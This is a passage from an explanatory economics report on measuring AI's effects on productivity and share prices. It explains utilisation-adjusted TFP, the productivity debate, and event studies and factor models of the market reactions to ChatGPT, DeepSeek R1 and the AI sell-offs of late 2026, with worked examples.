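| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37,000,000 |

The industry's claim about the growth of internet traffic was once true. Traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later, doubling roughly every four months. Growth then returned to the yearly doubling of the early 1990s, but the industry kept quoting the exceptional rate. By the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

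Odlyzko (2010), writing on a mailing list for network operators, explained that between 1997 and 2001 UUNET's executives were usually talking about the capacity of the company's own network. Capacity is what a company has built, and it can grow much faster than the traffic customers send over it. On the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew by 88 percent a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew by 165 percent a year.

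A similar confusion occurred in 1998, when JANET, the network for British universities, doubled its transatlantic capacity. Its press release described brisk use of the new link as evidence of suppressed demand, but the network's daily records, which Coffman and Odlyzko checked, show that traffic rose by less than a third.

US telecoms companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the crash of 2000 to investors' discovery that existing and planned capacity far exceeded traffic. Telecoms shares collapsed even though internet traffic was still doubling every year, faster than traffic on any other communications service. A forecaster who used those shares to measure the internet's progress would have been wrong during both the boom and the crash.

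### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

Gordon's correction for the boom depended on an estimate of normal growth, which nobody can observe. Basu, Fernald and Miles Kimball developed another approach that starts from data firms report.

When orders rise, a firm that cannot hire at once gets more out of the people and machines it has. Staff work faster and machines run an extra shift. Growth accounting counts hours and machines but not effort or running time, so the extra output appears as TFP even though no one has improved the technology. Economists call this a change in utilisation. Effort leaves no record, but the length of the working week does, and a firm short of capacity tends to lengthen the week, demand more effort and run its machines longer all at once. Basu, Fernald and Kimball therefore estimated, for separate industries:

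**output growth = γ × input growth + β × growth in hours per worker + technology growth**

Here γ allows for doubling all inputs to more or less than double output, and β is the extra output that has usually come with a longer working week. Suppose γ is 1, β is 1.2, and output grows by 4 percent, inputs by 2.5 percent and hours per worker by 0.5 percent. Ordinary TFP growth is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 percent. Utilisation accounts for 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 percentage points of this, leaving 0.9 for technology.

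Fernald built a quarterly series of total factor productivity for the US business sector that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes it, and forecasters can use it to check whether a good quarter for productivity came from a busy economy or from something more lasting.

The correction matters because ordinary TFP can even move in the opposite direction from technology. In their 2006 paper, Basu, Fernald and Kimball found that when technology improved, firms used less labour and invested less in the first year, and output changed little. Output rose over the following years.

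AI could cause the adjustment to overstate technology growth. If software lets people finish their work early and employers shorten the week, hours per worker fall, and the formula treats the fall as slack and adds it back. Even when the formula works, the result is an estimate of all technical change in the economy, along with any measurement error, and AI is only one contributor.

### AI in the productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

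Building data centres adds to demand, as investment in computers did in the late 1990s, so it can raise the utilisation of workers and machines elsewhere and lift measured TFP before AI saves any labour. It also automatically adds to capital deepening, as computers did, whether or not the new capacity is worth its cost. One difference is that the United States imports much of the equipment, so more of the gain from making it more efficiently appears in other countries' statistics.

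A comparison between industries avoids some of these problems, because a boom in demand should also reach industries with little use for AI. Soto and colleagues sorted US industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. The high group was information, finance, and professional and business services. The low group included utilities, construction, hotels and restaurants, and transport. In their data to mid-2026, output per hour grew faster in the high group, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time, which gives little reason to credit generative AI with the difference.

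Experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. Soto and colleagues give two reasons why these gains may not appear in aggregate figures. A programmer who writes code 10 percent faster does not make the firm 10 percent more productive if the delay lies in testing or approval. A gain in software also may not carry over to construction. Measurement is another problem, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, which can make a service that becomes cheaper look as if it had shrunk.

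Economists disagree about what to conclude. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over in that time, about 5 percent, by the average saving on each, about 14 percent. Both inputs come from evidence on early models, so rapid progress since then is the best argument against his estimate. The estimate also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

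Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why weak productivity figures might be misleading. A firm adopting a new general-purpose technology first has to retrain staff, redesign its work and build its own tools. Statisticians count these hours but mostly do not count what they produce. If a firm moves 2 percent of its staff time from serving customers to building AI systems, its measured productivity falls by roughly 2 percent even though it is making a valuable investment. Later, when the investment raises output, measured productivity rises faster than the technology is improving. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs. Economists who hold this view can accept that the totals show little so far and still expect large gains.

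The figures for 2025 and 2026 cannot yet settle this disagreement. An effect of the size Acemoglu expects would be too small to detect given the revisions, which for 1996 had a standard deviation about eight times as large. Even an effect as large as that of computers in the late 1990s would only slightly exceed that standard deviation. The J-shaped account is hard to test early on because it fits both weak figures now and strong ones later. Its supporters could strengthen it by predicting which industries should recover first, and when. If the industries that spent most on AI in 2025 rise above their own past trends, and the gap remains after revisions and adjustment for utilisation, that will be much stronger evidence for an AI effect than the national total can provide.

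## Share prices after ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

Productivity figures cannot isolate the effect of a single AI model, but share prices may react to one within days. Economists have used event studies to examine the reactions to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and DeepSeek's publication of R1 on January 20, 2025. An event study compares a share's return around an event with an estimate of what the return would have been without it.

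### How an event study works

The counterfactual comes from the share's usual relationship with the stock market. The analyst takes a period before the event, often six months or a year, and calls it the estimation window. On the daily returns in that window the analyst fits the market model:

**share's return = α + β × market return + error**

The number β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. The number α (alpha) is its average daily return when the market is flat. The analyst then turns to the event window, the days on which the news should have reached investors, and calculates for each day:

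**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window. In this invented example, β is 1.5 and α is zero.

| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0% | +1.5% | +2.5% | +1.0% |
| 2 | −2.0% | −3.0% | −1.0% | +2.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 3.5 percent, although the share itself rose by only about 2 percent.

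Alpha can be misleading for AI companies whose shares were already booming. Such a share might have an alpha of 0.2 percent a day, so over 11 days it would have to beat the return predicted from the market's movement by 2.2 percentage points to have an abnormal return of zero. Some studies leave alpha out for this reason.

A share's returns also differ from the market model's predictions on ordinary days, and the errors in the estimation window show by how much. If those errors have a standard deviation of σ and are independent from day to day, the standard error of a cumulative abnormal return over L days is about σ × √L. For a share with a σ of 2.5 percent, that is 2.5 percent over one day and 6.1 percent over six, so an abnormal gain of 5 percent would stand out over one day but not over six. Longer windows also include more unrelated news.

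Averaging over many firms should reduce the noise, but less than it seems. Suppose 100 firms each have a cumulative abnormal return with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and the average is 1.2 percent. If the firms' errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 5 ÷ √100 = 0.5 percent, and the result would look significant. But all 100 firms went through the same days. If investors sold software shares that week for some other reason, the errors of every software firm in the sample fell together. With a correlation of ρ between any two firms, the standard error becomes:

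**standard error of the average = σ × √[(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N]**

Even a correlation of 0.1 between firms' returns raises the standard error from 0.5 to 1.65 percent, which is more than the gain of 1.2 percent. Adding firms hardly helps, because the standard error never falls below σ × √ρ, or 1.58 percent here. One remedy is to combine the firms into a portfolio and compare its return in the event window with its returns on other days, which already reflect the firms' tendency to move together.

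### Nvidia on January 27, 2025

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 percent, erasing roughly $600 billion in market value (McKenna 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). The Morningstar US Market Index fell by 1.45 percent (Hansen and Alpert 2025, *AI Stock Rout*). With an illustrative β of 2 and no alpha, the market model predicts a fall of 2 × 1.45 = 2.9 percent for Nvidia, so the abnormal return is −17 + 2.9, or about −14 percent. If Nvidia's daily return normally differs from the model's prediction by 2.5 percentage points, the abnormal return is more than five standard errors from zero, which is too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

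However, Nvidia is itself a large part of the index. A company worth about $3.5 trillion, in a US stock market worth roughly $60 trillion, makes up about 6 percent of it. Suppose some news concerns Nvidia alone and cuts its share price by 10 percent. The index then falls by 0.6 percent. The model takes this for a fall in the whole market, predicts that Nvidia should lose 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 percent, and reports an abnormal return of only −8.8 percent. In general, for news that hits one company with a weight of w in the index:

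**measured effect = (1 − β × w) × true effect**

On January 27, Nvidia accounted for about 0.06 × 17 = 1.0 of the 1.45 points the index lost. The rest of the market fell by only about 0.5 percent, and subtracting twice that leaves an abnormal return of −16 percent. But the rest of the market also included companies hurt by the same news. Hansen and Alpert report that large growth companies lost 3.11 percent on average, while large value companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their profits and assets, gained 1.69 percent. If the value companies stand in for the market, the model predicts a gain for Nvidia, and the abnormal return is about −20 percent. That probably overstates the abnormal loss, since investors may have moved some money from AI shares into value shares, raising their prices.

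For Nvidia, the choice changes the size of the fall but not the conclusion. It matters much more for the AI sector as a whole. Suppose AI companies make up a third of the index and have a β of 1.5, and news about AI cuts their shares by 6 percent while all other shares stay flat. The index falls by 2 percent, so the model predicts a 3 percent fall in AI shares, and only the remaining 3 percent, half of the true effect, counts as abnormal. The model also predicts a 1.5 percent fall for the other companies, which have an average β of 0.75. Because their shares did not move, they show an abnormal gain of 1.5 percent, and an analyst could easily conclude that the bad news for AI was good news for everyone else.

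The simplest fix is to measure the market with an index that excludes AI companies, although choosing which ones to exclude requires judgement. Using several factors doesn't solve the problem if AI shares dominate one of them.

### A week's delay and other news

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, a US market holiday, so the first trading day after the release was January 21. By the close on January 24, Nvidia's shares were about 3.5 percent higher than before the release. An event study with a common window of two or three days would have found that R1 was good or neutral news for Nvidia.

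The facts that alarmed investors on January 27 were already public, but more people knew them by then. McKenna cites DeepSeek's claim that it had developed the model for under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure in December 2024, and it covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. Over the weekend before the fall, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The fall therefore marks when investors' beliefs changed, which was later than the technical progress itself.

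It is better to choose the event window using something other than share prices. Starting it on the day the price fell, which the delay makes tempting, is circular because nearly any share has a bad day within a week or two of any event. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) used Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the release date and peaked on January 28. Its event window covers the six trading days from January 21 to January 28.

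A window that long includes other news. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20 and said he was considering 25 percent tariffs on Canada and Mexico. On January 21, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, which was good news for chipmakers. On Sunday, January 26, Trump threatened Colombia with tariffs in a dispute over deportation flights, and the two governments settled it that night. The Federal Reserve began a two-day meeting on January 28 and left interest rates unchanged on January 29, the day after Zhao's window closed.

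The pattern of gains and losses on January 27 makes it unlikely that tariffs or interest rates caused the fall. Apple, which makes most of its iPhones in China and would suffer from a trade war, rose 3.3 percent. Power companies that investors had bought because data centres need electricity fell further than Nvidia, with Vistra losing 28 percent and Constellation Energy almost 21 percent. Utilities less tied to AI, such as Duke Energy and Southern, rose, whereas worry about interest rates would have pushed down utilities as a group. A fear that AI would need fewer chips and less power explains the pattern much better.

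### Who gained from cheaper AI

The AI component of the fall was thus large, even though the news behind it was AI progress. R1 made a given capability cheaper, which hurt suppliers of chips and power but should have helped firms that buy AI.

Zhao looked for such a gain among 3,474 US firms, excluding AI developers and companies in the computer and chip industries. A firm counted as exposed if anyone on its 2023 and 2024 earnings calls used a term from a list about generative AI, such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". The calls took place before R1's release, so the release could not have affected which firms counted as exposed. Over the six-day window, exposed firms earned cumulative abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others. Zhao estimates that the 733 exposed firms gained roughly $200 billion in total, a third of what Nvidia lost in one day. AI providers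 and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent.

Several of Zhao's checks address other explanations. Neither firms that discussed tariffs on their calls nor firms that discussed the presidential election showed a significant gain. These are useful placebos because tariffs and the new presidency were the obvious competing news. Exposed firms also had no higher share returns than others in the six trading days before the release. The gain after the release was larger among firms that were short of money, which fits the idea that R1 made AI affordable, and among firms with reason to keep their data away from an outside provider. The gain did not reverse in the following month, though by then new tariffs were also moving share prices.

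Zhao uses robust standard errors, which allow some firms' returns to be noisier than others but assume that errors are uncorrelated across firms. Because every firm has the same event dates, this assumption probably makes the result look more certain than it is. However, the regression compares firms within the same industry, which removes shocks that hit a whole industry equally.

The other weakness is that Zhao dropped AI suppliers from the sample but left them in the market index used to predict the other firms' returns. As a hypothetical example, if the suppliers' losses took 1.5 points off the index and exposed firms had a β 0.3 higher than other firms, the model would add 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 points to the gap between the two groups, more than a third of the measured effect. Using an index without AI suppliers would show how much the bias matters.

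Investors may also have been wrong about the suppliers. An analyst at Morningstar, quoted by Hansen and Alpert, kept the firm's estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share and doubted that the big chip buyers would pause their plans. By June 2025 Nvidia's shares had recovered the whole loss. An abnormal return measures how much investors changed their views on the day, and they can later reverse that change.

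### Scoring firms by their workforce

The release of ChatGPT is a harder case, because no single share rose or fell as sharply as Nvidia's did in January 2025. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, looked for the effect by comparing firms whose employees do work that a chatbot could speed up with firms whose employees do not. Bledi Taska joined them as a fourth author on a longer version with the same title (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024).

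Their exposure score builds up in three steps.

1. **Tasks.** A US government database called O*NET describes 923 occupations through 19,265 tasks. Eisfeldt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model give each task a 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if this would need extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. About 14 percent of tasks scored 1 and 22 percent scored 0.5.
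2. **Occupations.** An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Telemarketers score 0.96 and computer programmers 0.85, while stonemasons score 0.
3. **Firms.** A firm's score is the average over its employees' occupations, which come from online profiles such as those on LinkedIn, as of March 2022.

For example, a firm with 30 percent programmers (0.85), 20 percent office clerks (0.74) and 50 percent stonemasons (0) would score 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.40. The average listed firm scores 0.35. Among the largest US companies, IBM has the highest score (0.49) and Starbucks the lowest (0.12).

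Using a language model to rate tasks is quick and repeatable, but the scores reflect only what ChatGPT could plausibly do in 2023. They also don't measure whether the firm or its workers benefit when a task gets faster.

### A portfolio that cancels market news

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted listed firms into five groups by their scores on November 29, 2022, the day before the release. They then calculated the return on a portfolio that buys the most exposed fifth and sells short the least exposed fifth. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which earns money if the price falls. They called it "Artificial Minus Human". Its return is:

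**long-short return = (β of exposed group − β of unexposed group) × market return + difference in AI effect + error**

If the two groups have the same β, the first term is zero. News that lifts the whole market by 3 percent raises the shares the portfolio owns and the shares it has sold short by the same amount, so the gain and loss cancel. The raw return also needs no index, which avoids the problem of an index that contains the signal. However, the return measures only the difference between the two groups. If ChatGPT had raised the value of every firm by 2 percent, the portfolio would have earned nothing.

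The portfolio earned an average of 0.45 percent a day over the 11 trading days from November 30 to December 14, or about 5 percent in total. Eisfeldt and colleagues based the length of this window on the number of Twitter posts mentioning ChatGPT, which passed 100,000 a day shortly after the release and was still around 50,000 a day two weeks later. Windows of one week and three weeks gave similar results.

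### The Federal Reserve chair's speech

On the afternoon of November 30, the day ChatGPT came out, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said in a speech at the Brookings Institution that the Fed might slow its interest-rate increases as soon as December. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 3.1 percent that day and the Nasdaq rose 4.4 percent. Hardly anyone had heard of ChatGPT when the market closed, so the speech must account for almost all of that rise.

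The long-short design removes the general market rise only if exposed and unexposed firms have the same β. With betas of 1.1 and 0.9, for example, the portfolio would have gained 0.2 × 3.1 = 0.6 percent that day without any AI effect. Eisfeldt and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each group's β times the market return, with β estimated over an earlier six-month period. The daily gain barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.44 percent. Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues add in their 2025 slides that the market fell during the two weeks. This is true if the change is measured from the close on November 30, because the S&P 500 then gave back about two-thirds of that day's gain. A rising market therefore cannot explain why the portfolio kept gaining.

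Interest rates are a more serious alternative explanation. A quarter-point fall in long-term rates raises the present value of a profit due in 5 years by about 1.2 percent and of one due in 20 years by almost 5 percent, so firms whose profits lie far in the future gain more. The most exposed group included software and technology firms, whose value depends heavily on distant profits, while the least exposed group included supermarkets and railways. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by about a quarter of a point between November 29 and December 14. The window also ended on the day the Fed announced its next decision, one day after an encouraging inflation report.

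If the exposed firms' profits came 15 years later on average, falling interest rates alone would have earned the portfolio more than 3 percent. The true difference in timing is probably much smaller. Investors traded mostly on inflation and interest rates in 2022, so the betas from that year already reflect much of each group's sensitivity to rates, and adjusting for those betas changed little.

Eisfeldt and colleagues ran other checks on the same question. The last column of this table shows the daily figure multiplied by the 11 days in the window.

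| Return on the long-short portfolio | Per day | Over 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.45% | 5.0% |
| Adjusted for the market | 0.44% | 4.8% |
| Adjusted for five common factors | 0.35% | 3.9% |
| The same, without technology-related sectors | 0.38% | 4.2% |
| Sorted within official industries | 0.30% | 3.3% |
| Sorted within groups of firms with similar products | 0.23% | 2.5% |

Adjusting for the five factors removes about a fifth of the gain. One of the factors is the gap in returns between growth and value shares, which tends to move with interest rates. Comparing firms within an industry should remove more of the interest-rate effect, because they are more alike in when they earn their profits. The last two rows make this comparison using thirds of each industry, while the other rows use fifths of the market. The firms at either end therefore differ less, and the gap should be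 smaller regardless of interest rates. The checks suggest that interest rates explain some of the 5 percent and that half or more of it has another source.

Eisfeldt and colleagues also ran a placebo test on the periods just before and just after the two weeks, and found no significant difference between exposed and unexposed firms. The portfolio also showed no trend over the three months before the release. Those months include a good test of its sensitivity to interest rates. On November 10, 2022, with no important AI news, an unexpectedly low inflation figure lifted the S&P 500 by 5.5 percent and cut the ten-year yield by about 0.3 percentage points. The portfolio's return on that day would be more informative than its average over several weeks, which can hide a one-day jump. If the return was close to zero, the Powell speech could hardly have affected the portfolio. Starting the window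 on December 1, after the speech, would be another simple test.

### Other explanations for the gain

Eisfeldt and colleagues weighted firms by market value, so large companies dominate both sides of the portfolio, and news about one of them can look like an AI effect. Tesla, one of the 15 large companies with the lowest scores, fell by about 13 percent during the window, as investors worried about demand for its cars and about Elon Musk's attention to Twitter, which he had just bought. If Tesla made up a tenth of the unexposed group, which is a guess, its fall alone would have added about 1.3 percentage points to the portfolio's return.

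Some exposed firms also sell AI or the equipment for it, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. Their shares might have risen because ChatGPT would bring in customers, whatever it did for their own staff. Eisfeldt and colleagues therefore ran a regression across individual firms:

**cumulative abnormal return = β × workforce exposure + γ × product exposure + industry effect + error**

They measured product exposure in four ways, including a Goldman Sachs list of likely AI beneficiaries and the share of each firm's workers with AI skills. Without these controls, a firm with a workforce score one standard deviation higher than another's had a share return 1.7 percentage points higher over the window. With all four controls, the difference was 1.4 points, so the effect of the workforce score appears to be largely separate from that of product exposure.

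Two economists who discussed the paper at conferences in 2025 raised other doubts. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, pointed out that the definition of exposure may affect the result. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT halves the time it takes, and such tasks may be the ones where software can replace people, so the finding that firms gained by replacing labour could follow partly from how the score was built. Dessaint suggested using a country without ChatGPT as a control group. China could serve, since ChatGPT was not available there. If Chinese firms with highly exposed workforces also outperformed in early December 2022, the cause was probably something other than ChatGPT. Zhao's results for R1 partly provide the reverse comparison, since exposed firms gained more in China than in the United States.

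Whelan (2025), in a discussion also called *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked whether investors had raised their profit forecasts or had become willing to pay more for the same profits. Share prices alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Whelan recommended looking at analysts' profit forecasts and studying more events, including DeepSeek and the tariff announcements, and argued that the available data limit what anyone can say about firm values and new technology. The 2025 slides follow the first suggestion at least partly. After ChatGPT appeared, analysts raised their forecasts of earnings per share more for exposed firms than for others, and the exposed firms' actual gross profits also rose relative to others' up to the third quarter of 2024. These results support the view that investors expected higher profits, but they cover two years in which many other things happened, so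 they are weaker evidence about the two weeks in 2022.

Repeating the study on later models is difficult. The portfolio rose again in early March 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the study's first draft reported a total gain of over 9 percent by the end of that month. Eisfeldt and colleagues decided against a formal event study of GPT-4 because investors had known for months that it was coming, and there was no single date on which they learned of it. ChatGPT's release was a surprise, but it widened access to the technology more than it improved the technology, since OpenAI had already offered closely related models to programmers.

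### When exposure changes sign

The main result, 0.4 percent a day, has stayed the same since the first draft in 2023. Gregor Schubert, a co-author of the paper, repeated it in May 2026 at a conference whose transcript is in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026). He also repeated the finding that the gains in 2022 were concentrated among exposed firms with large data sets of their own or staff skilled in managing data. Investors apparently thought that such firms could use the new tools better and that newcomers would struggle to copy them.

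The session's moderator, Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, pointed out that shares in some of the same companies fell sharply in February and March 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI released tools that competed with them. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaS apocalypse", after software as a service, or software rented online. Better AI thus reduced the value of many of the data-rich firms that had gained from it in 2022. A forecaster using the long-short portfolio to track AI progress would have mistaken the 2026 fall for a setback in the technology.

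The way an analyst measures exposure can change the ranking of industries too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) scores each firm by how closely its share price moves with growth in the use of AI models, rather than by tasks. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. By this measure retail is among the most positively exposed industries, whereas the workforce score puts Walmart and Target near the bottom. A portfolio that buys the firms with the highest scores and sells short those with the lowest earned 0.60 percent a week. Leaving out the weeks in which a leading laboratory released a new model reduced this to 0.34 percent. Returns were higher around releases, but the portfolio also gained in other weeks, so a gain in any one week is weak evidence that AI has just improved.

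## The fall in AI shares in November and December 2026

The event studies of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 removed only the movement of the whole market from a share's return. A factor model also removes other influences, such as interest rates and a slump in one industry. Two days in late 2026 when AI shares fell are good test cases for such a model, because news about AI companies arrived together with news about the economy.

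Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, and voters passed most of 41 ballot measures to slow data centre construction, according to Gioino's *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). AI shares fell steeply on November 5, which CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) attributes to fears that the election result would slow construction.

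On December 4, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 percent below its target, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late and had found a material weakness in its financial controls. The closing figures in the table come from Stanciuc (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and Xinhua (2026), *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*.

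| | November 5 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −7.8% |
| Ten-year US government bond yield | 4.90% to 4.84% | 5.08% to 5.02% |
| Economic news | Fewer claims for unemployment benefits, strong productivity growth | 6,000 jobs lost in November, oil 1.4% cheaper |

The fall on December 4 was narrow. With an hour of trading left, more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies closed down 6.4 percent, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, rose by more than 4 percent.

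### A regression with several factors

A factor model for Nvidia might look like this:

**Nvidia's return = α + β₁ × market return + β₂ × change in interest rate + β₃ × AI hardware return + remainder**

Each β is a loading, the amount Nvidia's shares usually move when that factor moves by one unit and the other factors stay the same. An analyst estimates the loadings from daily figures, perhaps for the past year, by finding the values of α and the three βs that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. The estimate of the interest-rate loading depends mainly on days when rates moved and the rest of the market did not.

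The estimates are imprecise. The standard error of a loading is roughly the standard deviation of the remainder, divided by the standard deviation of the factor and by the square root of the number of days. If the daily standard deviation is 2.5 percent for Nvidia's remainder and 1 percent for the market's return, a year of 250 trading days gives a standard error of 2.5 ÷ (1 × √250) = 0.16 for the market loading. With only three months of data, the standard error would be twice as large.

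A longer window would give more precise estimates of the loadings, but the loadings change over time. Nvidia once earned most of its money from graphics chips for gamers and now earns it from data centres, so its returns from five years ago reflect a different business. Borrowing also raises a company's beta, because lenders' claims stay fixed while shareholders absorb the gains and losses. Earlier research cited in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that firms investing more in AI later have higher market betas.

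### Building an AI factor

The simplest AI factor is the return on a portfolio of AI shares, such as the chip index. But chip shares usually rise and fall with the market, so it is hard to separate their effects in a regression, and Nvidia's market loading may shrink towards zero because the chip index already contains the market's movement. Analysts can avoid this by first regressing the chip index on the market and interest rates, then using only the part they don't explain as the AI hardware factor.

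An analyst can also estimate the factor from the data. A principal component is a weighted combination of many series, with the weights chosen to account for as much of their total variance as possible. The next component does the same for the remaining variance. If two shares have equally variable returns with a correlation of 0.8, their average accounts for 90 percent of the total variance and the difference between them for the other 10 percent. Across thousands of shares, the first component usually resembles the whole market.

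Principal components have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. *We found the AI factor (and it was there all along)* (Serfaty and Francis, 2026) does this for a statistical model of US shares. Serfaty and Francis work for SimCorp, which sells the model. They compared AI-linked shares with others using Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. In late 2022 one factor looked like an ambiguous contrast between growth and value shares. By 2026 it clearly represented AI hardware, including chips, memory, networking and power equipment.

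Since mid-June 2026 this factor has explained more of the variance of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, than the first principal component has. This can happen because the first component explains the most variance across all the shares in the model, while the index gives the most weight to the largest companies, many of which depend on AI. SimCorp has a commercial interest in the finding, but the finding fits how the market behaved on both days.

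### Nvidia's return on December 4

The table below breaks down Nvidia's return using the three-factor regression. The market and yield movements are real, but the loadings are illustrative.

| Factor | Movement | Loading | Contribution to return | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | −7.8 |
| Market (S&P 500) | −1.47% | 1.8 | −2.6 | −5.2 |
| Ten-year yield | −0.06 points | −6 | +0.4 | −5.5 |
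| AI hardware | −4.3% | 0.9 | −3.9 | −1.6 |

1. **Market.** A loading of 1.8 predicts a fall of 1.8 × 1.47 = 2.6 percent, which leaves 5.2 points.
2. **Interest rates.** A loading of −6 means that Nvidia's shares lose 6 percent for each percentage point that yields rise. Yields fell by 0.06 points, which should have helped the shares by 0.4 percent, so the unexplained fall grows to 5.5 points.
3. **AI hardware.** The chip index fell by 6.4 percent. With a market loading of 1.6 and a rate loading of −5, it should have lost 2.4 points because of the market and gained 0.3 because of yields. The AI hardware factor is therefore −6.4 + 2.4 − 0.3 = −4.3 percent. Multiplying by Nvidia's loading of 0.9 gives −3.9.

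The last 1.6 points are specific to Nvidia. An error of that size is common on ordinary days, so the model cannot show that the late filing had any effect. But some of Nvidia's news may also have hurt other chipmakers. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that ended up in China. If investors concluded that export rules would tighten, they would have sold chip shares generally, and the model would have attributed the resulting fall in Nvidia's shares to the hardware factor.

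Minute-by-minute prices would help more than better loadings. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell after the news site Semafor said the filing would be late, so an analyst could compare prices just before and after Semafor's report. Time zones similarly separate the OpenAI news from New York trading. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15 percent gain to a 7 percent loss before the Tokyo market closed, hours before New York opened.

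### AI inside the market factor

As in January 2025, the market index includes the AI shares themselves, so most of the market's contribution to Nvidia's fall on December 4 probably came from AI too. The technology sector of the S&P 500 fell by 3.8 percent. On the rough assumption that the sector makes up a third of the index, it accounts for 1.3 of the 1.5 points the index lost, and the other shares together fell by only 0.3 percent. If we treat those other shares as the market, the same loading of 1.8 explains 0.5 points of Nvidia's fall instead of 2.6.

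The distortion is much larger on November 5. With a loading of 1.8, the S&P 500's fall of 4.4 percent predicts a 7.9 percent fall in Nvidia, which leaves only 1.4 points unexplained. This makes Nvidia's day look fairly ordinary given the market's fall, although Nvidia lost more than on December 4 and investors were worried about data centres. But the market fell largely because AI shares did. Four of the 11 sectors were up during the day, with consumer staples gaining 1.5 percent.

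The choice of days also affects the estimated loss. On November 4, the first trading day after the election, the S&P 500 rose by 1.6 percent as oil fell by more than 8 percent and investors seemed to hope for steadier policy. Nvidia fell by 3 percent, while the model predicted a gain of 2.9 percent, so its abnormal return was −5.9 percent. Adding the next day's abnormal loss of 1.4 points gives a two-day abnormal loss of 7.3 percent, most of it from the day before the crash.

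The share price moves on November 4 fit well with fears of limits on data-centre construction. Vistra, a power company, fell by 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell by 13 percent. Some of the biggest technology companies, which pay for the data centres, rose. On November 5 Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell too, by 2 to 4 percent each. By then other technology companies had also reported weak results, and Qualcomm and Arm both fell by about 11 percent. The election probably started the fall, but it does not explain all of it.

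### Why interest rates move technology shares

As in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, interest rates matter most to companies whose profits lie far in the future. Investors discount those profits at a rate that includes the interest they could earn on government bonds. If a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever, its value is:

**share value = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)**

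Suppose the discount rate is 9 percent. A company whose payouts grow 2 percent a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.02) = 14.3 times next year's payout, and one whose payouts grow 6 percent a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.06) = 33.3 times. If the discount rate rises to 10 percent, the slower-growing company loses 12.5 percent of its value, falling to 12.5 times next year's payout, and the faster-growing one loses 25 percent, falling to 25 times. The faster-growing company loses more because more of its value comes from distant payouts, which a higher discount rate reduces more.

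Higher rates also make it more expensive for AI companies to borrow for data centres. This effect can be severe for a company such as CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, even if its profits are not far in the future.

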